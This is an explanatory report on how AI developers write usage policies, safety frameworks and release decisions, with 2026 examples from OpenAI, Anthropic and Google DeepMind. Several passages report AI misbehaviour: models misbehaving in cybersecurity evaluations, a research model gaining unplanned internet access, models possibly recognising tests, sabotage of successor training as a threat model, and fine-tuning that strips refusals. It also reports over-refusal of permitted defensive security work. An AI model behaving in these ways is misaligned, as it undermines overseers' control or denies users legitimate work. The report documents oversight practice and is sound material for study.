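# How generative AI developers set and publish usage policies and release decisions

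## What developers release and what they publish about it

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, speech or video in response to instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. A developer is a company or group that trains such a model and decides how to release it.

Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. The developer can keep the weights private and let people use the model through an app. It can also sell access to other businesses, whose software sends requests to the model through an interface called an API. Or it can post the weights online, so that anyone can run or alter the model. That choice affects how much control the developer keeps and how well it can enforce its rules for users.

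### From finished training to public use

OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and described the process step by step. The company's own staff used the model first, and even their access required a decision, because OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be able to find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's safety framework (a published plan for which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and how it responds if it finds one), that ability counts as "Critical" and calls for safeguards inside the company as well as outside. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass tests of whether they stay within their instructions, then go through a period of restricted use, before staff could widely use them as coding agents. OpenAI paused internal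 work that did not meet the new controls.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received an internal report on those safeguards and made a recommendation. The company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

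OpenAI did not release the model's weights. Under the company's plan, quoted by 9to5Mac, a limited set of organisations would get access on the first day. ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users would follow over the next few days, along with customers of OpenAI's API and of Amazon's cloud service, AWS. OpenAI had also used a staged release for GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic split its launch that week between two configurations of a single model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable is the configuration for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

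Developers make separate release decisions about individual features. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. It also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a task that seems to be going beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI left the monitor off one of its API interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

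OpenAI has applied a single set of rules to all its products since October 2025, so Astra did not get a separate policy. The current edition, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20. To deal with abuse, OpenAI can send an account that crosses a risk threshold to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then watch the account more closely, make the model refuse more of the user's requests, invite the user to apply for a vetted programme, cut off certain abilities, or suspend or ban the account.

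Developers still make decisions about a model after launching it. For example, OpenAI updated Astra's system card on September 29 with an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

### The documents and whom they bind

Several kinds of document surround a release like this one, and they are easy to mix up.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
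|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy (or acceptable use policy) | The developer | Users, including businesses that build on the model | Warning, limits, suspension or ban |
| Terms of service | The developer | The person or business that accepts them | Loss of access, or a contract claim |
| Model licence | The developer that posts the weights | Anyone who uses the weights | A legal claim, if the developer learns of the breach |
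| Specification of model behaviour | Staff across the developer | No user; it is a target for training | The developer retrains the model or rewrites the text |
| System card | The developer, with some results from outside testers | Nobody | Correction of errors |
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer itself | Depends on the company's own governance and on local law |
| Threat report, on misuse the developer found and stopped | The developer | Nobody | Correction of errors |

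A usage policy binds users through a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are "a contract between you and Anthropic" and include the usage policy, so a person who starts using Claude accepts both at once. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* lists separate commercial terms for the API and for team and enterprise plans, and another set for schools. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page shows a similar division between contracts for individuals and businesses. OpenAI also has terms for particular products, and under its *Service terms* (2026), these prevail wherever they conflict with the main agreement.

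Anthropic and OpenAI can penalize users without going to court. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company warn a user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects a violation. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access, and lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

Those penalties all depend on the developer running the service. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no account to lose, so the rules have to be in the licence. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, an April 2024 Stanford survey of 30 developers, Klyman noted that the use restrictions in one common family of licences, the Responsible AI Licenses, had not yet been tested in law, and that few people would be paid to enforce them. Klyman still expected the restrictions to have some effect, since most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a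 clear rule even if nobody enforces it.

Developers often post a model card, a short description of a model and its intended uses. Its guidance can look like a rule, but a model card is not an enforceable contract. Klyman recorded in *Foundation Models Without Acceptable Use Policies* that the card for Meta's music generator, MusicGen, advised against using the model to make music that people would find disturbing or offensive, but Meta had attached no usage policy. The licence was a standard Creative Commons one for non-commercial use.

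System cards grew out of the same practice and have become much longer. The card for OpenAI's Astra covers test results, safeguards and the findings of outside firms such as Irregular, which tests models for hacking ability. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the previous model, and repeated this finding in its shorter *Safety overview* (2026) for readers who would not open the full card. But the developer chooses what a system card includes. The chapter on safeguards, for example, summarizes an internal report and omits details that could help attackers. OpenAI also revises the card after launch. On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test.

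### From developer to end user

Many people who use a model never deal with its developer. A developer may sell access through a cloud company, which resells it to a deployer, a business that builds a product on someone else's model. The deployer's customers are the end users. For instance, an insurance company's claims chatbot might run on Claude through a cloud provider and a software firm, and the policyholder using it may not know that any of them are involved.

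Anthropic's usage policy formally covers everyone in that chain, including people using Anthropic's apps, businesses on the API, customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of products with Claude inside. In practice, some rules apply only to some of these parties. Anthropic requires any chatbot that talks to the public to disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Only the deployer can comply with or break this rule. The policyholder, however, could break the ban on using Claude to forge documents while the software firm did nothing wrong. Yet that person may never have accepted a contract with Anthropic, and has no account that Anthropic could suspend.

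When someone misuses an application built on a developer's model, whether the developer can identify that person depends on the deployer. OpenAI lets API customers attach a "safety identifier" for each end user to their traffic, so that it can act against one person without affecting the rest of the application. The identifier is optional, and without it OpenAI can identify only the deployer's account. Cutting off that account would affect everyone who uses the product.

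Klyman described how customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers other companies' models, had to accept a separate agreement for each model, which often referred to the developer's usage policy. Cloud companies also have their own usage policies, which do not exactly match the developers' policies. It was often unclear from developers' public documents whether a reseller had any duty to enforce the developer's rules, and Klyman doubted that a cloud company would have the expertise to enforce rules stricter than its own.

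Rules can also become outdated when intermediaries pass them on to customers. The documentation of Databricks, a data-software company, contains a copy of the October 29, 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). A customer who relied on that copy today would miss the restrictions on training other models that OpenAI has since spelled out. They would also miss a new requirement that anyone running a platform that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models get OpenAI's approval first. The requirement doesn't apply to ordinary apps that only use a model for their features.

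A contract can also loosen the rules for one customer. Anthropic says it may tailor its use restrictions for certain government customers, so the public policy does not always fully describe what a given user may do.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly can no longer see how the model is used downstream. Klyman compared enforcing usage policies over an API to content moderation on social media, and called strict enforcement "near impossible" once a model runs on the user's own machine.

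### A rule for users and a refusal by the model

A usage policy sets rules for the people who use a model. Developers limit what the model itself will do by training it to refuse certain requests and by adding classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block suspect ones.

OpenAI publishes how it intends its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. A few of its rules are fixed. For example, no instruction from a user should get the model to help build a bomb. Most of the rest are defaults, which users and deployers can change. In one worked example, a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan, and the model is supposed to write it without moralizing.

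The Model Spec describes a target that OpenAI's publicly available models do not yet fully match, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Training may lag behind changes to the text or accidentally instil the wrong habit, and no training process can cover every situation users present.

A usage policy can allow a task that the model won't complete. For example, a security engineer who has found a flaw in her own company's software may want a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic's policy expressly allows such work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. OpenAI's policy bans breaching "another's system", but this one belongs to her employer, so her request breaks neither policy. Yet when OpenAI tested Astra on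 defensive security tasks with its ordinary safeguards, the model completed only 2.4% of those that required a proof-of-concept exploit. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%.

The engineer's purpose and the usage policy are the same in both settings, but OpenAI knows more about her in one than in the other. A model usually cannot tell an authorised tester from an attacker with a plausible cover story, so the developer has it refuse nearly everyone and then makes exceptions for people it has checked. Anthropic therefore states in its policy that hitting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". OpenAI also has Astra refuse a broader range of security requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk.

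A usage policy can also forbid uses that the model does not refuse. OpenAI prohibits users from training rival models on its models' answers. But a request for a worked solution to an algebra problem looks the same whether a student will read the answer or a competitor will train on it, so the model has no reason to refuse.

### Kinds of developer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are usually counted among the largest labs. They train general-purpose models that write, code and increasingly act on their own. The safety frameworks mainly cover dangers that come with these broad abilities, such as autonomous hacking.

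Some companies specialise in one medium, as Midjourney does in images and ElevenLabs in voices. In Klyman's 2024 survey, both kept their restrictions inside their general terms of service. The medium affects which uses a company bans. An image company has less need to ban malware, while ElevenLabs prohibited using its voices to trick people into giving up passwords. Only six of the 30 developers in the survey were of this kind, with three making image models, two video and one audio. Nineteen made language models and five worked in several media.

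Companion-chatbot companies, such as Character.AI, offer invented personalities for users to talk to, often at length. They can be both developers and deployers. In 2024, Character.AI warned in its terms that use of its service might also fall under CreativeML Open RAIL-M, a public licence for open models, which suggests that the company was building partly on other people's work.

Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's count publish open weights, among them Meta, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. This group overlaps with the others, since Stability AI, for example, is an image company that releases its weights. All 12 attached some restrictions, so strictly speaking their models were not open source, because open-source licences by definition allow any use. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi banned only a handful of harmful uses of its Falcon 180B model, but it barred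 anyone from offering the model to others through an API without its written permission. Some models had no usage policy, including Mistral's Mixtral and Grok-1 from Elon Musk's xAI. Loose rules could be a selling point. Mistral advertised its models as "customizable at will" at a time when OpenAI was telling customers about its monitoring for misuse.

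## How the largest labs decide whether a model is safe to release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each compare what a new model can do with limits they published in advance. Their safety frameworks name a few kinds of disaster that a model might make easier to cause, such as a biological weapons attack. For each one, the lab sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Staff test the model, judge whether it has reached the threshold, and make a case that the safeguards are good enough. Senior executives usually make the final decision.

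The labs write their own safety frameworks and revise them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in its ninth version, in force since July 8, and five of the nine date from this year. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17. OpenAI published a major revision of its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. This August it said it was rewriting the document again, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has also published a separate framework to show how it complies with new laws, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

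### The thresholds

The table gives the main thresholds in wording close to the labs' own. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 edition and Google DeepMind's from version 3.0 of September 2025.

| Risk area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Lower: the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Higher: it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel weapons. | High: it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human help. | It gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. |
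| Hacking | No threshold in the framework. | High: it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: it finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits without human help. | It gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. |
| AI research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. | High: it is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher. Critical: it fully automates AI research, or yields a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. | It speeds up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable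 cost. |

Some of these terms are more precise than they look. Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerns weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. In Anthropic's definition, the people using the model are a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes, and the model replaces expertise held by perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

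OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks differ most on hacking. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity led it to restrict Astra even inside the company. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills, reports the results in system cards and puts extra classifiers on Fable, but its framework does not name a level of hacking ability that would require these steps. The framework does have a threshold for misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A model reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive systems, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors.

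Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025).

### Tests, safeguards and sign-off

In October 2024, Anthropic gave up on specifying tests and a pass mark in its framework. It had found that fixed tests could miss new risks or exaggerate old ones, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff now have to write a safety case, which argues from all the evidence that a model is below a threshold or, if it is not, that the safeguards are adequate. This approach is more flexible, but Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

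Once a model reaches the lower biology threshold, Anthropic applies protections it calls ASL-3. They include classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), and security measures against theft of the model's weights. At the higher threshold, Anthropic would extend these protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats.

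Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further than its own plans. At the higher biology threshold, it recommends safeguards that hold up even against well-funded and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic lists its plans and the recommendations in adjacent columns, so readers could mistake the recommendations for promises, but it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

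Anthropic has set some goals that outsiders can check. In February it aimed to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with reward programmes run between April and September, and completed the goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

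Executives at Anthropic also judge the overall risk. Specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The report then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. At least 200 employees can read it without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Outsiders get a redacted version, in which Anthropic must acknowledge each redaction. Anthropic also produces system cards for individual models.

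At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, as it did with Astra, while a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case before it deploys a model broadly, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels and a higher security standard but calls the governance section thin, because the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. That criticism applies in some degree to all three labs, since none of their frameworks requires anyone outside the company to agree before a model is released.

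### If a competitor releases first

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

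Anthropic's current policy makes delay depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay as needed to match them. If a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, neither commitment applies, so Anthropic may choose to delay but doesn't have to. If it goes ahead mainly because others already pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with those competitors, and the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report.

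The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. ConductAtlas notes a related caveat in Google DeepMind's framework that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too.

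These clauses address a real problem, since one company's restraint does little good if another releases a model with the same ability a month later. But they also weaken the frameworks when commercial pressure is greatest, and each company judges for itself whether the conditions apply.

### The biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are again one model with two levels of safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical or security work must apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Before the launch, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed its higher biology threshold, and concluded that it had not.

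The judgment was already close for the previous model, Mythos 5.1. In September, Anthropic concluded that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so it had reached the lower threshold. The company also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about a more capable model ten weeks later.

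No lab can test the higher threshold directly, because that would mean developing a new weapon. Evaluators have to test parts of the work and infer whether a team could put them together. A model's success in other sciences makes this inference harder. During prerelease testing, the 5.2 model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. These results make it less safe to assume that the model cannot do what only a few experts can, although they do not show that it could design a pathogen or get one to work in a laboratory.

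The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model had not crossed the threshold. He doubted, however, that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Anthropic's 2023 policy partly addressed that worry with a safety buffer, so that testing would give warning while a model was still well short of the threshold. The buffer was a sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic removed it in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions of that kind. Anthropic (2026) had explained at the time that the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. If a future model improves abruptly, Anthropic may find out only after training it. Mowshowitz's doubt therefore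 applies to the method in general, even for someone who agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2.

Fable would still be protected if Anthropic were wrong about this threshold, because its ASL-3 protections already apply at the lower one. Crossing the higher threshold would mainly widen the range of requests they cover. A mistake could matter more for Mythos, because its users get looser safeguards.

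### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work on some of its models twice in 2026, announcing the first pause on August 18. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had determined that Astra, then unreleased, posed a Critical cybersecurity risk, a level at which its framework committed it to pausing development while it worked out safeguards. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* describes the finding more cautiously, as preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in an earlier cyberattack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It also said that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, though the attack had made them more urgent.

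For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This limits how much monitoring that reasoning can reveal.

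The second pause began on September 20, less than three weeks after Astra's release, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It described its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But someone first has to notice the problem and give the order, and the August target for raising an alert was half an hour.

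OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI had already done this with Astra and has now made it a general rule. The earlier review matters because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it, as the September incident showed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

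Anthropic took a different position in August, saying that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause and citing its 186-page Risk Report. The Next Web reported that Anthropic considered a pause unnecessary as long as those safeguards held.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If Anthropic is wrong about this, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company's precautions would prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists limitations, including that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

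METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. But METR's main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, and it gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

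The review weakens the argument Anthropic made in August, even though METR agreed with its conclusion. A model's limited ability is a good reason for confidence only until the model becomes more capable. Anthropic's policy allows a safety argument to rely heavily on limited ability at first. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the policy calls for the argument to rest mainly on evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the model's tendencies, but METR found that evidence inadequate.

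Anthropic had already raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in September, citing recent incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Anthropic's AI-research threshold

The threshold for AI research has been the hardest to define. Anthropic includes it because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers in quick succession. By February 2026, the company was saying that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed the earlier version of the threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July.

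Under the current definition, doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. For example, if three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient bring a ninefold improvement in a normal year, a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold improvement in the same time. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

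In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by that date. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

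METR published that review on November 5. Four days later, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, and the pace of research across the company can meet the threshold even if no single model does.

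Counting expected progress lets Anthropic act earlier, since benchmark results reflect research that has already happened. But it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

Crossing the threshold did not require a halt. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy calls for ambitious research on security, more systematic tests of alignment, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of sabotage or theft by people or models. It also requires Anthropic to publish risk reports on this work and have at least one outside expert review them. The competitor clauses apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross this threshold. Anthropic had just judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross it, so it is unclear whether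 those clauses apply to any model yet.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had acted proactively and not because of any incident. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the pause differently, as a halt to general releases of new advanced models.

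In a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants lawmakers to consider a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

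These steps came amid criticism from researchers once close to the company, some of whom argued that Anthropic had pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replied that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Amodei argued that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but admitted that leading also speeds up the field and that Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling this tension. A six-week delay is a real disadvantage in a race where, by Amodei's account, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is short compared with the open-ended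 pause that Anthropic promised in 2023.

### Embedded assessors and redactions

METR could calculate the 1.97 figure only because Anthropic showed it a private version of the report. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had this access, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

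OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with the company.

Neither company can veto a report, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. For its November review, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic's policy also bars formal reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic describes such reviews as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for them.

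Redactions had a large effect on METR's other November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. It said the material was confidential and could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, because the danger in question is faster AI development. But five days later, Anthropic cited its expectations for future models as a reason for declaring the threshold met, and the public still could not check them.

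## Who gets access to a model and in what form

After a developer decides that a model is safe enough to release, it still has to choose who may use the model and in what form. A model that would be too dangerous as a download may be acceptable with filters, or if only fifty chosen companies can use it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from closed to open: the developer can keep the model to itself, release it in stages, run it for users in an app, sell access through an API or cloud service, offer it as a download, or publish everything. More open releases spread power over the technology more widely but leave the developer with fewer ways to limit harm.

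### What the developer keeps control of

The table follows Solaiman's order but lists staged access as access for selected partners, which is usually the first stage. It also adds fine-tuning, in which customers train a hosted model further on their own examples.

| Form of release | What the developer can monitor | What it can change or withdraw | What outsiders can study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | All use by staff | Everything | Only what the developer publishes or shows to evaluators |
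| Selected partners | Partners' requests, within the terms of the contract | The model, the safeguards and each partner's access | Partners can test the model, but the contract may limit what they publish |
| Hosted app | Conversations and accounts | The model, the filters and each account | Answers to questions typed in by hand |
| API | Requests and answers, but often not the end user's identity | The model, the filters and each customer's access | Answers to thousands of automated tests |
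| Fine-tuning | Training examples, and use of the customised model | All of the above, including the customised model | How further training changes the model's behaviour |
| Open weights | Nothing on other people's machines | Only future versions and their licences | The model's inner workings, and the effects of any alteration |

Customers who can fine-tune a model can undo the refusals its developer trained into it with only a few examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's API, using ten harmful examples and less than 20 cents' worth of training. Even harmless training data weakened the refusals somewhat. The customised model stays on the developer's servers, though, so the developer can screen its answers or delete it.

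A model with open weights is not necessarily fully open. Someone who downloads the weights can examine the model in detail but can't see what the developer trained it on unless the developer also publishes its data and training code.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried gradual release with GPT-2, a text model that was remarkable at the time for writing several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. When OpenAI announced the model on February 14, 2019, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, along with the training data and code. The company worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse.

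OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights in May 2019, one with 774 million in August and the full model on November 5. The gaps gave outside researchers time to study one version before the next came out. Solaiman, then at OpenAI, was the first author of the company's report on the staged release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University asked readers to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-weight version 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger from more credible text. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong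 evidence of misuse.

It is hard to know whether OpenAI's delay in releasing the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 prevented any misuse. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, posted a replica they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. A comparable model was therefore available to anyone more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

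OpenAI's early fears also turned out to be too narrow. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reported that people had misused GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, for much more than disinformation, including spam promoting dubious medical products. OpenAI could see this because it had released GPT-3 through an API, whereas it had no such view of how people used GPT-2.

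### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because its tests had shown that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them by itself. In one test, Anthropic gave the model a set of crashes in the Firefox browser. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned the underlying flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably. However, the test left out some of Firefox's normal defences, and almost every success used the same two bugs. Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but could not break out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software.

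On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Its safety framework, which has no threshold for hacking, did not require this. About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to WaveSpeedAI. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor the partners' requests but did not block any, even for exploit development, because defenders need to do that too. Its protection against misuse therefore depended mostly on choosing the right partners.

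Those partners also learned about flaws before anyone else. In May, Anthropic changed its rules to let them share important findings outside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that the change followed pressure from lawmakers and others who argued that restricting these findings could disadvantage smaller organisations.

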